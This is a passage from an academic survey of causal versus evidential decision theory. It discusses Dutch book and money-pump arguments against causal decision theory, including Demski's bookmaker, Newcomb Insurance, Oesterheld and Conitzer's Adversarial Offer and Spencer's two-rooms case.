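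The same method works for any act A whose causal expectation U(A) differs from its conditional expectation V(A). The bet pays out only if the agent does A. If V(A) is higher, it pays her winnings minus U(A). If V(A) is lower, it pays U(A) minus her winnings. Before the choice, the bet is worth her credence in A times the difference between the two expectations, but during the choice it is worth nothing.

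This agent passes the averaging test. Her causal expectation is $490,000 below her conditional expectation for taking one box and $490,000 above it for taking both, so the differences cancel in the average. The bet stops them from cancelling because it pays out on only one of the acts.

A shrewder agent would foresee the sale and refuse to pay $200 for something she was about to sell for $100. The bookmaker can prevent this by making the second offer whether or not she accepts the first, as in Demski's earlier version. If she doesn't own the bet when she chooses, she will still follow CDT and accept $100 to take the other side of it. Beforehand, she values that prospect at $100 − $2,450, or −$2,350, while buying the bet now and selling it later costs her only $100. She therefore buys it, knowing she will sell at a loss, to protect herself from her later choice.

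### What the bookmaker needs

The agent must have some positive credence in the act. If p is her credence in taking one box, the difference between the two expectations is 980,000(1 − p). With its constant adjusted to match, the bet is worth

9,800 × p(1 − p)

before the choice. That is $2,450 when p is 0.5, about $97 when p is 0.01, and nothing when she is certain. Demski thinks that agents with limited powers of reasoning can tolerate small losses of this kind, so he is less troubled by a large difference in expectations when the act is very unlikely.

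The bet must also not change her choice. Holding a bet on taking one box may give her a reason to take one box. At credence 0.5 CDT gives this reason no weight, but her credences could drift while she deliberates. If she became 90% confident of taking one box, the bet would add $3,920 to that act, which is more than she gets for taking the second box. Demski proposes keeping the bets small. If the bookmaker divides by 1,000 instead of 100, she can win or lose at most $500 on the bet. He might then sell it for $20 and buy it back for $10, and her best option would be to take both boxes and sell the bet back, whatever the opaque box held.

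Finally, the argument requires that the offers not change her credences. The offer to buy the bet back splits each act in two, and her credences in "one box, keep" and "one box, sell" must still add up to 0.5. One critic objected that buying the bet would change the agent's expected utilities and then her choice, so the argument might only limit how far the two expectations can differ. Demski answers that Dutch book arguments normally add bets to a situation without asking whether the bets change it, and he sees no reason to forbid such situations here except to save CDT.

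The assumption is harder to defend when an act is evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose a computer agent slightly prefers the left of two paths, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. The right path has a utility of −10 and a cosmic ray has a utility of −1,000, so the right path has a causal expectation of about −10 and a conditional expectation of about −1,010. If a bet were large enough to make the right path attractive, taking that path would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray, since the agent might take it for the money. Demski again proposes smaller bets, which seem to help, but they make the guaranteed loss tiny.

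### Agents who know what they will do

A CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT can work out that she will take both boxes. Her credence in taking one box is then zero, so she won't buy the bet. The argument still covers only the act of taking both boxes, and once she is sure she will do that, the act's causal and conditional expectations are both $11,000.

Demski accepts that his argument doesn't apply to acts the agent knows she won't perform. But he thinks realistic agents rarely know exactly what they will do, even when a fixed procedure determines it, because they may not have finished working out its result. He also points out that a decision theory is supposed to advise people who don't already follow it. Causalists rely on this themselves in the smoking lesion problem, where it is hard to see how someone who always followed CDT could be in the position described.

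A weaker result holds for acts to which the agent gives zero credence, provided that we can define a conditional expectation for them. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a bet on such an act and later charges her to cancel it. CDT then ranks doing the act and paying the charge above doing the act without paying. She suffers no guaranteed loss, since she won't do the act, but Demski thinks the ranking is bad enough on its own.

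In Newcomb's problem the causalist still seems to have a good reply. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, says that an agent should act on her expected utilities only if they are consistent with high confidence that she will maximise expected utility. The agent with credence 0.5 fails this condition, because CDT favours taking both boxes whatever her credences are. If she takes both, her bet is void, and without the second offer she would have lost the whole $200. The causalist could therefore blame her loss on poorly predicting her own choice.

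This reply doesn't work in Damascus, where CDT itself prevents the traveller from being certain, so Demski's argument is much stronger there than in Newcomb's problem. At the resting point, her credence in staying is 0.5625, and staying has a causal expectation of 4.5 and a conditional expectation of 1. Suppose she is offered a bet that, if she stays, pays 4.5 minus her payoff. It is worth 0.5625 × 3.5, or about 1.97, to her before she chooses, and nothing while she is choosing. She would therefore buy it for 0.2 beforehand and sell it for 0.1 while choosing, losing 0.1 whichever city she picks. Both cities maximise causal expectation, so she meets Joyce's condition, and her credences are exactly the ones he recommends.

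Her uncertainty might instead come from a random device. Designers sometimes make a learning program try every act occasionally so that it can discover the results. Suppose such an agent intends to take both boxes, but the device occasionally makes it take only one. It buys Demski's bet because of those occasions. When the agent takes both boxes as intended, it sells the bet, which was void anyway. When the device makes it take one box, the agent still holds the bet and will probably win, so it does not face a guaranteed loss.

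Demski agrees that a bookmaker can't exploit this agent. He replies that CDT's *recommendations* still amount to a Dutch book, because CDT ranks selling above keeping for every act, including taking one box. But the recommendation to sell with one box is about deliberately taking one box. When the device intervenes, the agent hasn't chosen to do that, so it isn't clear that CDT has given bad advice about that event.

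### Has the agent learned anything between the offers?

A causalist might say that the agent can reasonably change her mind, because considering an act tells her that she is going to perform it. Demski answers that supposing an act doesn't tell her she will do it, and that she observes nothing new between the offers. Even if she did learn something, she would sell the bet *whatever* she learned, and someone who can foresee that shouldn't buy it. The bookmaker uses only her two expectations and her credence in the act, all of which she knows, so he has no inside information.

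She might instead blame a lack of self-control. Before the choice, she values the bet at $2,450 and would happily commit herself to keeping it. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2010) shows in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. The Opt-Out Dutch book raises the same issue with an agent who pays to avoid making a later choice.

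Demski thinks EDT needs this excuse less often. When payoffs depend only on what the agent does, and not on what she would have done in other circumstances, EDT's advice about a choice is the same beforehand as at the time. This is true of the ordinary Newcomb problem, where CDT's advice changes once the predictor has filled the boxes.

### What Demski concludes

Demski concludes that causal and conditional expectations should agree for any act to which the agent gives positive credence just before choosing. He does not think this favours EDT over CDT. CDT is the more general theory, because counterfactual expectations can exist for acts with zero credence, where ordinary conditional expectations are undefined. He also thinks that another problem, Troll Bridge, favours CDT over EDT, provided that CDT's expectations agree with the conditional ones.

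He uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, whether or not the counterfactuals are about physical causes, so FDT must pass the same test. It passes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor models the agent's decision procedure, because taking one box is then worth $990,000 under FDT, which matches the conditional expectation. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth −12 under FDT but its conditional expectation is −37.5, so an agent who is unsure whether she will smoke is vulnerable to the same bet.

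If the two expectations must agree for every act a traditional causalist might perform, they rank those acts in the same way, and she can no longer favour taking both boxes while thinking she might take only one. Her theory then gives the same advice as EDT about those acts, though it derives that advice differently, and it can still differ from EDT about acts she is certain not to perform.

### Can a deliberating agent have credences about her own acts?

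The bookmaker needs the agent to have a credence about what she will do. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that someone deciding what to do should have no such credence, a view Levi summarized by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Spohn argued in 1977 that people's credences about their own acts play no role in deciding, since people choose the act they like most however probable it is. He also thought that bets couldn't measure these credences. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives the example of an agent who prefers B to A but would switch for a gain of more than 4. She will pay 10 for a ticket that returns 15 if she does A, because the gain of 5 is enough to make her switch. She will refuse to pay 4 for a ticket that returns 6 if she does A, because a gain of 2 is too small. Both tickets have the same odds, so her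 willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't measure how likely she thinks A is.

Levi (2007) gives a more elaborate argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose an agent prefers taking both boxes, and she can buy a ticket that pays $10 if she does. She can choose the boxes and the ticket together, so any price below $10 gives her a sure profit. If her betting price measures her credence, she must be certain she will take both boxes. But Levi thinks an act isn't an option for an agent who is certain she won't perform it. Taking both boxes would then be her only option, and principles of rational choice would never have any options to rule out.

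To avoid this result, Levi denies that she should have the kind of credences about her options that determine expected values. He doesn't claim that credences of some other kind would be incoherent, only that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to perform two acts together, and one of them alone, but not the other alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve, and happier still to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate unless he is sure he will swerve. Likewise, an agent might take both boxes and buy the ticket for nearly $10, but refuse the ticket if she weren't sure which boxes she would take. Levi answers that she chooses the ticket and the boxes as a package, so she can't be unsure about the boxes when she buys the ticket. If she has to price the ticket separately, he says, she isn't yet deliberating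 about the boxes.

Rabinowicz grants that a bet on one of an agent's current options can't measure her credence that she will take it, because the offer itself may change that credence. He concludes that credences don't always have betting prices, which seems more reasonable than concluding that the credences don't exist. He also suggests measuring them by asking the agent to name a price for a bet on her own act, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell the bet at that price. She then has no new reason to perform the act or to avoid it. If she wants to guard against the worse of the two possibilities, the only safe price is the one that matches her credence.

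He also thinks these credences are useful, because an agent can spend less time on options she is unlikely to choose, and because her changing credences explain the instability in Death in Damascus. Joyce relies on them in the same way, though he is unsure how they should change. In his example, *Murder Lesion*, shooting a king is worth 10 if the agent lacks a brain lesion and −10 if she has it, because the lesion would make her miss. Refraining is worth 0. At the resting point her credence in the lesion is 0.5. If deliberation doesn't change how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, her credence in shooting ends at 0.6. If it doesn't change how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, her credence in shooting ends at 0.4. Joyce leans towards 0.4 but has no decisive argument for it. In either case, Demski's bet on shooting is worth 3 before the choice and nothing during it,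 so the bookmaker doesn't have to settle which is right.

In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce argues that CDT doesn't force agents to predict their own acts, but that the ability to form beliefs about them is essential to agency. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes his reply to the worry that an agent might reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Joyce agrees that this reasoning is always fallacious, but thinks that to avoid it, it is enough to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of that act's expected utility. CDT's formula has no term for that probability. But in Damascus, the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo still affects the result indirectly, through her credence about where Death is.

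Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. In Ramsey's account, a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. A bet on the agent's present choice just adds a prize to one of her options, so her bets cannot reveal a credence about that choice. Joyce uses "belief" for states that Ramsey would count as intentions. Joyce also accepts that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do, which Liu and Price think is most of what Levi's supporters wanted. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, even says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

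Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's thesis. If it were true, an agent would have gaps in her credences whenever she deliberated, and he argues that such gaps would threaten the ratio formula for conditional probability and the standard rule for updating on evidence. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about evidence, namely that an agent who is deciding cannot rationally take account of predictions about what she will do. An agent could obey that rule and still have a credence about what she will do, which she sets aside while deciding.

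You can also predict that you will do something without having decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists control your thoughts with a chip and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from this evidence. Deciding to walk would also give you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for walking.

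Even if Levi is right, his thesis gives CDT only limited protection from the bookmaker. It allows credences about *later* choices, and Demski's agent prices the bet before she starts choosing. The thesis does remove CDT's figure of $500,000 from the choice itself. By the laws of probability, her credences in Newcomb's problem must satisfy

P(one box) = [P(million) − 0.01] / 0.98

An agent with no credence in taking one box therefore can't have a credence that the million is there. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, isn't a proper decision problem, and that CDT and Jeffrey's version of EDT are both in doubt to the extent that they conflict. But an agent who accepts that taking both boxes is better whatever they contain doesn't need a credence that the million is there. With the smaller bet, taking both boxes and selling is her best option whether or not the million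 is there. She still loses $10 if she was unsure beforehand what she would do.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a puzzle about successive choices in which the agent bets after choosing her boxes rather than before. Schwarz analyses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

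| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Betting "right" has the higher expectation when she is more than 75% confident that the predictor is right, and she is almost certain that he is. So when she chooses her boxes, she can foresee that she will bet "right". Given that bet, she does better by doing what he predicted, whether that is taking one box or both. CDT therefore allows either choice, as long as she is confident that the predictor foresaw it.

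But whatever the prediction was, "one box, bet right" pays $50 less than "both boxes, bet wrong", and "both boxes, bet right" pays $50 less than "one box, bet wrong". Two-boxers say you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of acts, and CDT violates the extended principle here. He concludes that the argument for two-boxing is now unmotivated.

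EDT recommends taking one box and betting on "right", which pays $125 if the predictor is correct. FDT recommends the same if the predictor models the agent's decision procedure. This sequence also pays less than an alternative whatever the prediction was, but that is a flaw only under a principle that neither theory includes.

Schwarz replies that the original principle is about making the best of one's present situation, and that the agent controls only her present act, so she should treat her later acts like those of another person. If two prisoners betray each other, each might have done better under some other combination of choices, but neither could bring that combination about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing boxes can't also choose how she will bet. This is a good reply to the general principle, but it is less satisfying in Newcomb Insurance, because the prisoners want different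 things, whereas the agent has the same aims at both stages and learns nothing relevant between them. Schwarz recognises this difficulty and works out what the timing changes.

He begins with a predictor who can foresee that the agent will be undecided but not which way she will then go. If she had to choose her boxes and her bet together, no combination would be ratifiable. She could settle only into perfect indecision between "one box, bet wrong" and "both boxes, bet wrong", which is worth $75. If she makes the choices one after the other, she can settle on one box and expect $125, settle on both boxes and expect $25, or stay undecided and expect $75. The version of CDT that Schwarz prefers picks the best of these, so she takes one box and bets "right". Separating the choices therefore changes what she should do and raises her expected payoff from $75 to $125.

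### Which principles of consistency should a causalist accept?

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz lets the agent in this puzzle toss a coin to decide which boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she could settle on a complete plan, the only ratifiable one would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong". This plan pays $125 on average if the $100 is there and $25 if it isn't. Since the predictor can only guess, the plan is worth $75 overall. If she makes the choices separately, she can still take one box, bet "right" and get $125.

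More control leaves her worse off because the predictor responds to it. With the contents of the box held fixed, the coin plan is at least as good as taking one box and betting "right". Both pay $125 if the $100 is there. If it isn't, the coin plan pays $25, while taking one box and betting "right" loses $75. But an agent who can choose a whole plan can't settle on taking one box, so the $100 is less likely to be there.

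Schwarz uses such cases to test four principles for agents whose basic desires are stable and who receive no relevant news between choices. He compares two versions of CDT. The permissive version allows any ratifiable option, and the best-equilibrium version allows only the ratifiable options with the highest expected utility once chosen.

| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
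| If a plan is rational to choose in advance, each of its acts is rational to choose when the time comes | Holds, except perhaps in some odd cases | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest expected utility now, each of its acts will have the highest expected utility after the earlier ones | Fails | Fails |
| If a plan is rational to choose, the rest of it is still rational to choose after the agent has carried out the first part | Holds | Fails |
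| If a plan has the highest expected utility given that the agent will follow it, so does each of its acts in turn | Holds under two assumptions | Holds under two assumptions |

The principle in the second row fails because some plans look best only while the agent expects not to follow them. "Both boxes, bet wrong" has the highest expectation while she is confident of taking one box. Once she has taken both, she will think the predictor expected this, so the bet on "wrong" will look terrible. The principle in the last row avoids this problem by evaluating the plan conditional on her following it.

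One of its two assumptions is that the agent always knows what she would do later if she made a given choice now. The other is that if she is certain she will perform a sequence of acts, she is also certain that choosing the first would lead her to perform the rest. The first assumption often fails when several later acts are equally good. An early act that leaves her unsure which of them she would pick might then have a higher expectation than any definite plan that begins with it. Schwarz leaves these cases, the odd ones in the table, unresolved.

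He rejects the third principle for best-equilibrium CDT because of a case with two buttons. The agent decides whether to press one, and then whether to press the other. A reliable predictor has set the payoffs:

| | Predicted: first button only | Any other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Presses both | 12 | 10 |
| Presses the first only | 12 | 0 |
| Presses the second only | 12 | 0 |
| Presses neither | 15 | 0 |

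At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. If she were sure of pressing only the first, she would prefer to press neither. Once she has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so stopping there becomes ratifiable too. Stopping is worth $12, while pressing both is worth $10. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should therefore stop after the first button, even though pressing both was the only plan she was permitted to adopt at the start.

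A causalist who wants her plans and choices to match has a reason to prefer the permissive version. Schwarz doubts that the third principle matters much, because it concerns what to do after carrying out part of a plan, even if doing so was irrational. He adds that, apart from the odd cases, best-equilibrium CDT violates the first principle only where control over the whole sequence is bad news about the agent's options.

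Gallow put a harder case to him, with three boxes arranged in a circle. The agent picks a box, and can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one. The predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted she would end up with, $100 in the next, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Let x be her credence that she will keep the box she first picked. The causal expectation is 100x − 100 for keeping it and 100x − 60 for swapping. Swapping is better by $40 whatever x is, so she pays to swap. If the predictor is never wrong, she is certain to lose $60, because she ends up with an empty box that she could have picked for nothing.

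Schwarz replies that the agent should keep her box if the predictor can't foresee how her initial indecision will end. If the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she should swap. He suggests that the case may fall outside his principles, because an agent who picks at random and then sees which box she has picked has learned something she couldn't have predicted. He still finds the case worrying, because the agent prefers to keep her box before she sees which one it is. Yet she already knows she will prefer to swap as soon as she finds out, whichever box it is.

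## The Adversarial Offer: paying for boxes one expects to be empty

Gallow's circle of boxes guarantees a loss only if the predictor is never wrong, and Demski's bookmaker must trade with the agent twice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a simpler case they call the Adversarial Offer. In it, a seller whose predictions are right three times out of four can expect to profit from a single sale to a CDT agent.

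The seller is selling two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about money, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she can't predict.

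Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong about him. The conditional expectation of buying either box is therefore

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

Declining is worth 0, so EDT recommends declining. FDT does too if the seller predicts by modelling the buyer's decision procedure. CDT recommends buying a box.

### Why one box always looks like a bargain

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected him to buy B1 and B2, and p₀ his credence that she expected him to buy nothing. The three add up to 1. B1 contains money if she expected him to buy B2 or nothing, and B2 contains money if she expected him to buy B1 or nothing:

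P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The two boxes' probabilities of containing money add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so it values buying a box with that probability at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 or more.

The proof's only assumption about the buyer is that his credences obey the axioms of probability. Unlike in the usual Dutch book, incoherent credences could prevent his loss. If he gave each box a 0.25 chance of containing money, he would keep his dollar, but those credences are incoherent because he knows that at least one box is full.

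Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth about 75 cents, and he could have foreseen this before he paid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is harder to dismiss than the complaint that two-boxers aren't rich. A two-boxer gets less than a one-boxer but doesn't lose anything, and since she expects the opaque box to be empty, she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. We also can't expect a theory to always earn the most, because one can invent a problem that rewards people for following a different theory. The buyer of an empty box, however, could have declined to buy. A seller who could predict CDT agents would also have a reason to set up this problem, whereas nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's.

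### The averaging test

Suppose the buyer has credence 0.5 in buying each box, and that whenever the seller is wrong, she predicted he would buy the other box. For each box, his credence that it contains money is then 0.5. CDT values each purchase at +$0.50, so the causal expectations average +$0.50. But he expects to lose $0.25 whichever box he buys, so his overall expectation is −$0.25.

The buyer fails the test by 0.75, which is the correlation term times the payoff term in the formula used for Newcomb's problem. The correlation term is 0.375 − 0.25, or 0.125. The payoff term is 6, because moving the money from B2 to B1 makes buying B1 better by 3 and buying B2 worse by 3.

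Further deliberation doesn't help him. If p is his credence in buying B1 and he is otherwise sure to buy B2, the causal expectations are:

Buying B1: 1.25 − 1.5p

Buying B2: 1.5p − 0.25

They are equal when p is 0.5, so he is already at the resting point that Joyce recommends. He cannot settle on declining either. If he were sure of declining, he would think that the seller had probably foreseen it and filled both boxes. If her errors about people who decline are split evenly between the boxes, his credence that a given box contains money would be 0.875, and he would expect to gain $1.625 by buying either one.

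### Paying 20 cents to avoid the offer

An expected loss may not persuade a causalist, since the dispute is about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a sure loss. To get one, they add an extra offer before the sale. If they let the buyer return his box for a small fee after the sale, a CDT agent who foresaw that he would return it might not buy it.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay this fee. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

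Buying a box isn't one of his options on Monday, so CDT treats it like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and that it will probably be empty:

Refusing to pay: 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

Paying: −0.20

He pays, and so loses 20 cents whatever is in the boxes. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

One might object that this isn't a proper Dutch book, because the bookmaker in a Dutch book shouldn't know more than the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller need never look inside.

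Monday's calculation seems sensible given what the buyer will do on Tuesday. If he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, he would still pay. The seller, who expects to make 25 cents on Tuesday, would rather the buyer refused.

### Is this worse than changing one's mind in Newcomb's problem?

Causalists already accept that CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem changes once the agent can no longer affect the prediction. Before then, CDT would even recommend that she pay to commit to taking one box.

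Evidentialists can hardly object, because EDT's recommendation changes in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Before the agent looks, committing to take only one box is evidence that it contains the million. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

In each of these cases, an event explains the change, either the predictor making the prediction or the agent seeing the money. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes overnight. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his preferences change only because CDT evaluates a present choice differently from past and future ones. They add that people often defend other changes of this kind by arguing that those changes don't lead to a Dutch book, whereas this one does.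 They are cautious about drawing conclusions from cases with several choices, but the original offer involves only one choice.

A causalist could repeat Schwarz's point that an agent controls only his present act and should treat his later acts like another person's. Paying 20 cents on Monday would then be like paying to keep a reckless relative out of a casino. This is a fair defence of Monday's choice but a poor defence of CDT, because the agent is paying only to stop himself from following CDT's advice later.

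### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer develops this complaint into a principle in *An argument against causal decision theory*. He begins with the Frustrater, a case he devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The causal expectations of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box has a causal expectation of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope.

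Suppose that she must first choose between two rooms. She gets $35 in Room 1 and faces the Frustrater in Room 2. If she knows that she follows CDT, she expects to choose an empty box in Room 2, so she chooses Room 1. This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. According to this principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she knows that a particular option would yield a given sum to one in which every option would yield less. His reason is that a rational agent never prefers having fewer options.

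The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly, since they may be wise to avoid temptation. But an agent who follows CDT is protecting herself from a choice that is rational by CDT's standards. The buyer who pays on Monday breaks the principle in the same way, because paying costs him 20 cents for certain, while if he refused, he could decline the boxes and lose nothing.

Stating CDT in terms of imaging doesn't avoid the problem. If imaging on entering Room 2 split the agent's credence equally between taking each box, she might be indifferent between the rooms, but the principle requires her to prefer Room 2.

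Spencer thinks an agent can be led into a sure loss without being irrational. In his variant of Newcomb Insurance, a CDT agent may end up with a sure loss of $15 although another sequence of acts would have guaranteed her $25. Like Schwarz, he compares her earlier and later selves to two prisoners who betray each other, and he thinks both her choices are rational.

This excuse doesn't apply to the two rooms. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, then entering Room 2 and taking a box is worth $50 according to CDT, both before and after she enters. She ranks this above $35 at both times, yet she chooses Room 1. The opt-out case has the same structure. On both Monday and Tuesday, refusing to pay and then buying the better box is worth at least 50 cents according to CDT, yet the buyer pays to avoid it.

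### Could anyone make such predictions?

A causalist might deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough to profit from him. But the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. By guessing at random which box he will buy, she would be right half the time. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and

$2 / (1 − 2ε)

With 52% accuracy, the upper limit on the prize is about $2.08. If the seller sets the prize at $2.05, a CDT agent still values one of the boxes at 2.5 cents or more above its price, but loses 1.6 cents on average by buying it.

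Most people are probably at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Perhaps its opponents weren't trying very hard, or weren't reasoning as CDT requires. But a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however it reasons. If following CDT requires being unpredictable, then no such program could follow CDT, which would be a strange conclusion.

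Neal gives this defence a better basis. He argues that in any realistic version of Newcomb Insurance, someone who reasoned with CDT would in effect randomise in her head, even if she wasn't inclined to at first. A rule against randomising would then be a rule against using CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. If it does, it may protect human buyers, but it wouldn't protect the program.

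One could also say that CDT isn't meant for cases like this, just as a car isn't meant for driving underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little to say in reply, but they point out that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best, and that we would still need some theory to advise predictable agents.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer does have a coin that the seller can't predict. If he uses it to choose the box, he finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires him to use it. Under CDT, the coin's value is the average of the two boxes' values, so it is never higher than the value of the better box. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically is still following CDT, and he keeps losing money.

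The seller may also be able to predict that he will use a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. She could then leave both boxes empty, so that he wins nothing however it lands. But she may lose the sale, because a buyer who thinks she expected a coin will think both boxes are probably empty, and CDT may then imply that he should keep his dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest ways around this. The seller could watch the buyer and remove the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* him to lose about $1, so CDT would rule it out and he would be back in the original case. Or she could raise the prize to make up for his doubts. If his credence that both boxes are empty is 0.8, then for at least one box, his credence that it contains money is at least 0.1. A prize of $11 makes that box worth at least $1.10 to him. If she also gives two empty boxes a probability of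 0.8, and he finds the prize in only a quarter of the remaining cases, she expects to pay out 55 cents.

A rule that only ratifiable acts are acceptable would require the buyer to toss a coin. Buying B1, buying B2 and buying neither all fail, because a buyer who was sure he would choose any one of them would want to switch. Tossing a coin passes if the seller cannot predict how it will land. But if she leaves both boxes empty when she expects a coin toss, tossing fails too, and the rule again excludes every option.

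Graded ratifiability does no better if one extends it to three options in the obvious way. Someone sure of taking B1 would gain 1.50 by switching to B2, while someone sure of declining would gain 1.625 by switching to a box, so the rule favours buying.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, says the advice to buy on Tuesday comes from what Oesterheld and Conitzer call "orthodox CDT". In Schwarz's own version, an agent with no ratifiable act should remain undecided, and perhaps some process below the level of reasoning then determines what he does, so that he performs an act without having *chosen* it. The buyer might therefore end up with a box that CDT never told him to choose. But if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer still loses 25 cents on average.

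*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a simplified version of the case and questions whether rational agents should have to randomise. Some theories of learning require an agent to minimise regret, which is how much more she would have earned from the best single option, given what the boxes actually contained. The paper objects that an agent who minimises regret can end up earning as little as possible.

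With the two boxes, a buyer can have less regret than another and still lose more money. Suppose a seller who is never wrong repeats the offer many times. A buyer who always declines loses nothing, but both boxes are full every time, so his regret is $2 a round. A buyer who alternates between the boxes loses $1 a round, but his regret is only $1.50, because always buying the same box would have earned him 50 cents a round.

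### Choosing a whole policy

The sure loss arises because CDT's advice on Monday is inconsistent with its advice on Tuesday. One could therefore tell the buyer to follow the policy CDT would have had him commit to at the start, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. He can pay on Monday, or refuse and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. Refusing and buying nothing is always 20 cents better than paying, so policy-CDT never recommends paying, and the sure loss disappears.

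A buyer who follows policy-CDT still loses money on average. The original offer involves only one choice, so policy-CDT recommends the same choice there as CDT. In the opt-out version, the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, so one of the policies of buying a box has a causal expected value of at least 50 cents. The buyer will therefore refuse to pay to opt out, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, more than the 20 cents he would have lost under ordinary CDT.

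Policy-CDT also makes what an agent should do depend on earlier choices that no longer matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she could still influence the prediction, so the best policy then includes taking one box, and policy-CDT requires her to follow it on Saturday. If her first decision had come after the scan, policy-CDT would have required her to take both boxes. This violates separability, the principle that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on which choices she faced earlier.

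It is also unclear what policy-CDT recommends if the buyer's wife makes the decision on Monday, because a policy for one person doesn't obviously cover both of them. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow the same theory. Under ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep him from buying a box.

Spencer considers a similar repair for the two rooms. If the agent could choose "enter Room 2 and take a box" as a single option, CDT would favour that over Room 1. He rejects the repair because he thinks she can only choose which room to enter. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) develops a version of CDT that evaluates present and future acts in the same way. It satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's case, but Rothfus shows that it violates the principle in some others.

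### Risk aversion

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) defends CDT against the Frustrater by changing how it treats risk. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak, which starts from an act's worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, weighting each by a function r of its probability. For a cautious agent, r(p) might be p², so a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

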